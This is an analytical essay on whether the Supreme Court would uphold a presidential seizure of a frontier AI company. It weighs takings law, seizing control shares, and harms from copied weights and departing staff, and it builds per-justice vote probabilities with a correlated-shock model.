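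In *Horne*, the raisin case, Roberts's opinion held that the Fifth Amendment protects personal property, such as raisins or a car, as fully as land. He also rejected the argument that there was no taking because growers might share in the proceeds if the government sold the raisins. Under *Horne*, the Secretary could not avoid paying for the servers he took by leaving the owners their shares and dividends. But *Horne* concerned physical goods, and the weights are files. For the weights, the company would have a stronger argument under *Monsanto*, which treated trade secrets as property.

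### The price of two shares

A cheaper way to take control would be to seize only the shares that confer it. Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, argues that the share structure Anthropic plans for its public stock offering makes this possible. A trust will hold one special share that lets it choose most of the board. A company owned by the founders will hold another, with 50.1 percent of the votes. Neither share carries any claim on profits. Whoever held both would effectively control a company seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion.

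Porcaro expects a court to value the two shares above zero but perhaps far below the value of the company. Older law offers some support for this. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote in 1910 that compensation depends on what the owner has lost, not on what the taker has gained. The owner of a share that pays no profits loses no profits when the government takes it. Other investors could argue that the government had destroyed the value of their stock, but the offering documents warn them that the trust may act against their financial interests.

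Porcaro also warns that the approach would be novel, that shareholders would sue and that engineers might leave. Another weakness is that corporate stock is private property, as Somin (2026) argues in *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms*, which opposes Sanders' proposal that Congress have the government take half the stock of the major developers. A President acting without Congress would need legal authority to take two shares, just as he would to take the whole company.

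The low price could even hurt the government's case against an injunction. Its lawyers would have to argue both that later payment fully protects the owners and that the owners are due very little. A judge might well conclude that the payment would not make up for losing control of the company. But the low price would weaken Douglas's objection, because a President who spent a small sum would not be forcing Congress to find a trillion dollars.

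New directors could also settle or withdraw the company's lawsuit, and they would look more legitimate than officials occupying the offices. The trust and the founders would have to sue in their own names before the government used its votes.

### What a court could not give back

Black's second reason for rejecting the pay-later argument in 1952 was that government operation of a going business would cause damage that was hard to measure.

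The most obvious damage to an AI company would come from copied weights. A judge can order the government to delete every copy, but neither the judge nor the company can be sure that it complied. Officials and contractors will also have learned how the company trains its models, and a court can't undo that. In *Monsanto* the Court recognized that revealing a trade secret to others destroys the owner's property in it.

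The staff may also leave. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, a former employee of a frontier developer, argues that much of what such a company knows exists only in the heads of a few researchers. California does not enforce agreements that stop them from joining a competitor, and many are rich enough to quit. The essay imagines a government pushing a developer step by step toward state control. Senior safety researchers leave first, reorganizations slow everyone else down, and the government ends up running a company that has fallen behind. The scenario is invented, and a shared fear of China might keep more people from quitting than the essay supposes. But the point about timing is sound. If the leading developers overtake one another within weeks, a company that loses 55 days may get back a model that its customers have already replaced.

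The government would answer that an early injunction can do permanent harm too. If the company regained control and then sold access to a buyer with hidden ties to Beijing, no later ruling could undo the harm. Judges would take this risk seriously, but they could address most of it by forbidding foreign transfers while the case continued.

Cautious justices might handle both risks by imposing temporary conditions, as the Court did with wages in 1952. They could suspend an injunction but forbid the Secretary to copy the weights, retrain the model, share it with other agencies or replace the managers. Or they could return the company to its owners and let a federal monitor watch for transfers abroad. The second arrangement would protect the company much better, but either would keep the Court's eventual ruling from coming too late.

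A settlement is the other way the justices might never rule. In March 2025 Hampton Dellinger, who led an agency that protects government whistleblowers, gave up his lawsuit over his firing the day after an appeals court let the President remove him. The Supreme Court then dismissed the case as moot, meaning there was nothing left to decide. Investors might push an AI company to drop its suit after losing the first interim ruling, perhaps as part of a deal in which the government took a stake and promised to leave the managers alone. The President might also try to end the case by handing the company back. That would be harder if the government still had a copy of the weights, because the company could keep suing to get the copy back.

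## How likely is it that Youngstown would hold, and what would change the odds?

If the company survives the procedural fights and the justices vote on whether the President had the power to seize it, their past opinions suggest that he would lose. How confident we should be depends on how well people can predict the Supreme Court's decisions and on how the Court rules when the country is frightened.

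### How predictable is the Court?

During the Supreme Court's 2002 Term, researchers compared how well a statistical model and a group of legal experts could predict, before each argument, whether the Court would affirm or reverse the lower court. The model used only general features of a case, such as which appeals court it came from, and ignored the law and the facts. It predicted 75 percent of the outcomes correctly, against 59.1 percent for the experts. Martin, Quinn and Ruger report in *Competing Approaches to Predicting Supreme Court Decisionmaking* that the experts did slightly better on the votes of individual justices. The model did better on outcomes largely because it was better at predicting the votes of the five most conservative justices, including Sandra Day O'Connor, who often decided close cases.

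Later models have improved on this only modestly. Katz, Bommarito and Blackman, in *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court* (2016), used machine learning on nearly two centuries of decisions and got about 70 percent of both cases and votes right. Stiglitz, in *The Predictable Court* (2026), trained a language model on fifteen years of Supreme Court material to learn the sitting justices' habits. For the term that began in October 2024, the model correctly predicted 74 percent of votes and 82 percent of cases. Until then, crowds of human forecasters had done better than any algorithm. All these scores are less impressive given that the Court reverses roughly two-thirds of the decisions it reviews, so guessing "reverse" every time would get about two-thirds of cases right.

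General-purpose chatbots have a mixed record at predicting court rulings. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025), three older models picked the winning side 46 to 54 percent of the time in cases that had divided the judges. *Predicting the Court* (Stillwell and Harrington, 2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 on every argued case of the term that began in October 2025. Some of the predictions were surprisingly accurate, but the usual measures overstated the models' performance. Newer models have since replaced all four.

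Chatbots may also overestimate how often the justices disagree. Next Big Idea Club's *Forget Left vs. Right. Here's What Really Drives the Supreme Court* describes giving a popular model the briefs from every case of the 2024–25 term. The model predicted unanimous rulings in 21 percent of cases, but 42 percent were unanimous.

A case about the seizure of an AI company would be harder to predict than the average Supreme Court case. Models that predict the justices' votes can be trained on thousands of disputes about subjects such as sentencing or patents, but on only one comparable seizure, that of the steel industry in Youngstown. Experts also have little to go on beyond Youngstown and the justices' remarks about it.

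But an easy legal question can be predictable even if it is new. Trump was the first President to try to end birthright citizenship by executive order, and *How the Supreme Court both checks and empowers Donald Trump* reports that The Economist's forecasting program predicted he would lose 8–1. He did lose. The forecast for the AI company depends on whether its case is more like that one or the steel case, whose outcome surprised people inside the Court.

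### What Rehnquist saw in 1952

William Rehnquist, who later became Chief Justice, was clerking for Justice Robert Jackson when the steel case arrived. He expected Truman to win because Democratic Presidents had appointed all nine justices and the Court had been letting Presidents and Congress do more for fifteen years. Rehnquist later wrote that the result was "contrary to what one would have expected" from the usual methods of prediction (quoted in Adler 2002, *The Steel Seizure Case and Inherent Presidential Power*). Because the Court had good reasons to avoid the constitutional question and precedent did not settle it, he thought an evenly balanced case should have gone to the President.

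The other clerks were no better at predicting the outcome. Rehnquist recalled that they voted at lunch one day and split evenly, in an interview reprinted in *Supreme Court Law Clerks' Recollections of October Term 1951* (Hileman, Mikva and colleagues, 2008). Jackson told his clerks, "Well, boys, the President got licked," when he came back from the justices' private vote.

Rehnquist came to believe that public opinion had influenced the Court. Newspapers had widely reported the government's claim that a President's emergency power had no legal limit. A reporter asked Truman whether he could seize newspapers and radio stations too, and he answered that a President must do whatever is best for the country. Devins and Fisher, in *The Steel Seizure Case*, describe Gallup polls in which disapproval of the seizure grew after Judge Pine ruled against it. They think judges might have avoided the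 issue if it had reached them in late 1950 or early 1951, when Congress and the public still supported the war.

It also mattered that Congress had not declared war in Korea, which Truman had called a police action. Rehnquist remembered the country as ambivalent about the emergency because Americans were dying in Korea while people at home gave up very little. He reported a view that the case might have come out differently during a declared war. Hileman, who had clerked for Burton, read Burton's opinion the same way.

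The clerks were recalling the case fifty years later, and there is no way to test whether a popular President would have won it. The Justices could have given the same legal reasons for ruling against one. Still, the clerks' account is a reason for caution about the forecast for the AI company. A popular President who seized an unpopular developer would have an advantage over Truman, who was unpopular himself and faced steel companies that most of the country's newspapers supported.

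### Do wars change votes?

*The Supreme Court During Crisis* (Epstein, Ho and colleagues, 2005) examined every civil rights and civil liberties case the Court had decided over about six decades. It found that war made the justices less protective of rights, but only in cases unrelated to the war. *The Effect of War on the Supreme Court*, by the same researchers, suggests this is because, in cases directly about the war, the justices stop trying to balance rights against security and ask instead whether Congress and the President have checked each other properly. If that is right, it helps the AI company, whose main complaint is that the President left Congress out.

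Howell and Ahmed (2012), in *Voting For The President*, looked more directly at presidential power. They collected the Supreme Court cases from 1933 to 2007 in which the United States, a cabinet member or the President was a party, and used appearances by the Solicitor General to identify those that mattered most to the President. The justices were about 8 percentage points more likely to side with him during major wars than at other times. The difference was 15 points in cases about the meaning of a statute, but there was none in constitutional cases.

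That split matters here because a President who relies only on Article II is asking for a constitutional ruling. The result fits a theory Howell and Ahmed discuss, that judges in wartime look to Congress for guidance and cover and avoid making permanent constitutional rules. But the study offers little evidence about the most extreme cases, because justices may refuse a dangerous case or delay it until the fighting stops, and neither choice is recorded as a vote. Other research is mixed. Nancy Staudt's study of tax cases, which Howell and Ahmed summarize, found a 4-point gain for the government when Congress was preparing for a war and none during the war. Tom Clark found that federal appeals judges ruled against the government more often in wartime.

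In peacetime, Presidents have been losing some of their advantage in the Supreme Court. *The Decline of Supreme Court Deference to the President* (Epstein and Posner, 2018) found that the government's success rate peaked at nearly 80 percent under Ronald Reagan and has declined since. Feldman, in *How deferential is the Roberts court to presidential power*, found that justices on the Roberts Court had cast 49.39 percent of their votes for the United States through mid-2025, one of the lowest rates of any era. However, every justice whose votes he could compare supported the government more often under Republican Presidents. His count also omits emergency orders and cases that name the President or a cabinet secretary as a party, so it would have left out *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*.

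The most recent term suggests a political explanation for when this President loses. ABA Journal's *Supreme Court expanded Trump's power* counts two wins and three losses for his policies on the regular docket. Law professor Aziz Huq told the magazine that the majority agrees with Trump when he pursues long-standing Republican aims, such as control of the bureaucracy, and resists him when he departs from them, as he did on tariffs. Taking over a private company departs sharply from traditional Republican economics, so if Huq is right, the seizure would do badly even with justices who don't care much about Robert Jackson's categories.

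### The case for expecting the Court to yield

Skeptics doubt that any of this would survive a real emergency. Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule have called it "inevitable" that courts defer to Presidents in wartime. Their obvious example is *Korematsu v. United States* (1944). After Pearl Harbor, Franklin Roosevelt let the Army remove people from the West Coast, and it removed about 110,000 people of Japanese descent, most of them American citizens. Fred Korematsu stayed in his home town in California and was convicted of disobeying the exclusion order. The Court upheld his conviction, 6–3. Black wrote that the power to protect the country "must be commensurate with the threatened danger", and Frankfurter added that judges should not call an action lawless in war merely because it would be lawless in peace.

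Justices Black, Frankfurter and Douglas all voted to uphold Fred Korematsu's conviction in 1944, and all three voted against Truman eight years later. A skeptic would say they opposed Truman because the war was less frightening and the President weaker, not because their principles had become firmer.

The best reply is that Roosevelt acted with Congress's support, which puts *Korematsu* in Jackson's category of greatest presidential power. In March 1942 Congress made it a crime to disobey the military's exclusion orders, and prosecutors charged Korematsu under that law. The Court still required legal authority for detention during the war. In *Ex parte Endo*, decided the same day as *Korematsu*, it unanimously ordered the release of Mitsuye Endo, a citizen whose loyalty the government did not question, because neither Congress nor Roosevelt's order had authorized officials to go on holding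 her.

The reply is right about the law, but Endo won only after more than two years in custody, and a day after the government announced the end of the mass exclusion. In Korematsu, the Court also relied on military claims that proved unreliable. A federal judge threw out Korematsu's conviction in 1983 after evidence emerged that government lawyers had withheld information from the justices. Classified statements about Chinese AI could similarly mislead all nine justices at once, since they would all read the same statements.

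Fear probably does change what judges do, as the skeptics argue, but *Korematsu* doesn't prove that the Court lets a President act without Congress. Fear would hurt the company's case most if Congress had passed a statute supporting the President, or if the danger were too immediate to wait for one.

### A number for each justice

The percentages below are estimates for the test case, in which there is no war, no statute authorizing the seizure and no immediate physical danger. They assume that the Court rules on the merits and that nothing unusual influences the justices to vote the same way.

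| Justice | Chance of voting against the seizure | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sotomayor | 97% | Reads the President's duty to execute the laws as a limit on him |
| Jackson | 97% | Gives little weight to power built on the executive branch's own opinions |
| Kagan | 95% | A free-standing seizure power would make Congress's conditions pointless |
| Roberts | 92% | Rejected a President's attempt to make domestic law alone in *Medellín* |
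| Gorsuch | 90% | Treats control of private property as a matter for Congress |
| Barrett | 85% | Doubts that even Congress can hand over open-ended emergency judgments |
| Kavanaugh | 80% | Admires *Youngstown* but wants to leave room for an unforeseen crisis |
| Thomas | 60% | Requires a law before the government takes core private rights |
| Alito | 50% | Protects owners but has sided with this President in every major case |

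Differences of two or three points in this table mean very little. Larger differences reflect how much each justice has written about this sort of power and how often that justice has voted in this President's favor.

Some research would support lower estimates. Robinson's *Executive Branch Socialization and Deference on the U.S. Supreme Court* found that, in decisions from 1942 to 2007, justices who had worked in the executive branch supported it more, especially if they had served there for a long time. Six of the current nine have that background: Roberts, Thomas, Alito, Kagan, Gorsuch and Kavanaugh. This is one reason the estimate for Kavanaugh is no higher than 80 percent. But the tendency has large exceptions. Robert Jackson and Tom Clark, both former attorneys general, voted against Truman.

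The estimate for Gorsuch is open to dispute. An analyst writing for News From The States groups him with Thomas and Alito as the President's most consistent supporters, but Feldman found that Gorsuch voted for the United States less than 37 percent of the time, less often than any other current justice in the comparison. Both descriptions are accurate because his votes depend heavily on the subject.

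### Adding up the votes

If the votes were independent, knowing one justice's decision wouldn't help us predict another's. The calculation is then easiest to follow if we separate Thomas and Alito, the least certain votes, from the other seven.

The chance that all seven vote for the company is the product of their individual chances:

0.97 × 0.97 × 0.95 × 0.92 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.503

There is a 37.2 percent chance that exactly six of the seven justices other than Thomas and Alito vote for the company, and a 10.8 percent chance that exactly five do. Together with the chance that all seven do, this gives the company a 98.3 percent chance of winning at least five votes without Thomas or Alito. A vote from either of them would reduce the number it needs from the other seven.

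| Thomas and Alito | Chance of this split | Votes needed from the other seven | Chance of getting them | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both for the President | 20% | 5 | 98.3% | 19.7 |
| One for each side | 50% | 4 | 99.9% | 49.9 |
| Both for the company | 30% | 3 | Over 99.9% | 30.0 |

The contributions add up to 99.6 percent. On these numbers, the company would lose about once in 250 tries.

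That result isn't credible, because the calculation treats the nine justices' votes as independent of one another. It also gives the company seven or eight votes on average, although the Court divided 6–3 against the president over both the steel mills and the emergency tariffs.

### When the justices move together

Justices read the same briefs and classified statements, follow the same news, and try to persuade one another, so their votes are linked. *DRAssist* (2025), a paper on using language models to settle disputes, describes an earlier model by Roger Guimerà and Marta Sales-Pardo that predicted a justice's vote from the other eight justices' votes and past cases, and was right 83 percent of the time. The steel case may have depended on such a link. Hileman recalled a belief that if Burton had supported Truman, Clark probably would have followed. Those two votes would have given Truman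 a 5–4 victory.

A better estimate therefore allows for a shared shock, something that makes every justice more sympathetic to the President at once, such as a frightening intelligence report, strong public support for the seizure, or an unanticipated legal argument. The shock can also represent the possibility that the table's estimates are all too high for the same reason. For instance, the justices' old opinions about Presidents may be a poor guide to their views on AI.

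Suppose the chance of such a shock is 15 percent, and that it cuts each justice's odds of voting for the company to one-sixth. Gorsuch's odds fall from 9 to 1, which is 90 percent, to 1.5 to 1, which is 60 percent. Kavanaugh drops from 80 percent to 40, Sotomayor from 97 to 84, and Alito from 50 to 14. With all nine votes adjusted this way, the company's chance of getting five falls to 63.6 percent. Combining the two situations gives:

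0.85 × 99.6 + 0.15 × 63.6 = 94.2

**The estimated probability that at least five justices would vote against the seizure in the test case is therefore about 94 percent.** Nearly all of the remaining 6 percent risk comes from the shared shock.

The 15 percent and the one-sixth are guesses, not figures from a study, chosen to make a surprise on the scale of 1952 possible but unlikely. If the chance of a shock were 5 percent, the result would be 98 percent, and at 30 percent it would be 89 percent. Anything from the high eighties to the high nineties seems reasonable.

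### Four harder versions of the case

The same calculation works for cases with different facts. Each one below changes a single feature of the test case.

In the first column, the United States and China are at war, and the President still relies only on the Constitution. In the next, an AI model is within days of helping someone kill a great many people, its developer can't or won't stop it, and the Court must rule before the danger passes. In the statutory column, the country is at peace, but the government can plausibly argue that the Defense Production Act authorizes the seizure. In the partial control column, the company keeps its managers and model weights, but the President, again without a statute, installs an official who can veto new models and foreign customers.

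| | War with China | Imminent disaster | Plausible statute | Partial control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sotomayor | 90% | 70% | 90% | 95% |
| Jackson | 90% | 70% | 90% | 95% |
| Kagan | 80% | 65% | 85% | 90% |
| Roberts | 70% | 60% | 85% | 85% |
| Gorsuch | 70% | 65% | 90% | 85% |
| Barrett | 65% | 60% | 75% | 80% |
| Kavanaugh | 50% | 45% | 50% | 65% |
| Thomas | 35% | 40% | 45% | 50% |
| Alito | 20% | 20% | 25% | 30% |
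| Five votes if independent | 83% | 63% | 94% | 97% |
| Chance of a shared shock | 30% | 30% | 15% | 15% |
| Five votes after a shock | 7% | 1% | 20% | 33% |
| **Combined estimate** | **60%** | **44%** | **83%** | **88%** |

These are also estimates, and the combined figures are based on unrounded numbers. War and disaster have a higher chance of a shared shock because either would frighten all the justices at once.

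Howell and Ahmed found no wartime effect in constitutional cases, which would suggest higher war estimates than the ones given here. But few of the cases in their data can have involved anything as serious as fighting between nuclear powers, and Roberts and Gorsuch have both left the President's war powers open. The company would still have a modest advantage, because Truman lost during a war. A wartime President would have much less reason to rely on the Constitution alone, since he could cite the wartime seizure law.

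An imminent disaster is the only scenario in which the company is more likely to lose than win. Burton's reservation in 1952, the common-law exception for immediate danger and Kavanaugh's worry about unforeseen crises would help the President, and the three Democratic appointees would also hesitate to rule against the seizure. But the 44 percent applies only while the danger lasts. If the Secretary were still running the company six months later, the odds would return most of the way to those in the test case.

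A plausible statute lowers the company's chance of winning by about eleven percentage points, and Kavanaugh's vote shifts the most. If the company lost on that ground, *Youngstown* would still stand, because the Court would have ruled that Congress had authorized the seizure.

Taking only partial control of a company would help the President less than one might expect, because he would still have no law authorizing it. The justices might more readily tolerate an official with a veto than a Secretary running the whole company, but Justice Black's objection in Youngstown applies to both. A partial order that also relied on a statute would be much safer for the government, and its June order against Anthropic was probably of that kind.

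### Which assumption matters most?

The absence of an immediate physical danger affects the estimate more than any other fact. Assuming such a danger, with no other change to the facts, lowers the company's estimated chance of winning from 94 percent to 44 percent. Part of the drop comes from doubling the chance of a shared shock, but if that chance stayed at 15 percent, the company would still win only 54 percent of the time. Keeping it at 15 percent in the war scenario would put that estimate at 72 percent.

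Assuming that the justices' votes are correlated changes the forecast far more than changing any one justice's estimate. If the votes are independent, lowering Kavanaugh's chance of voting against the seizure in the test case from 80 percent to 50 would reduce the result only from 99.6 percent to 99.2. The forecast therefore stays roughly the same if one of the nine estimates is badly wrong, but not if all nine are wrong in the same direction.

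The government's lawyers would therefore do best to describe a long technological race as a danger that will arrive within days, and some justices might not challenge them. In the private conference on the steel case, according to notes quoted by Hileman and colleagues, even Robert Jackson said that if a President declared an emergency, "I will take the president's judgment." He still voted against Truman, but steel production was a familiar problem, and the justices could judge for themselves what a strike would do. Few current justices could tell whether a claim about next month's AI models was true.
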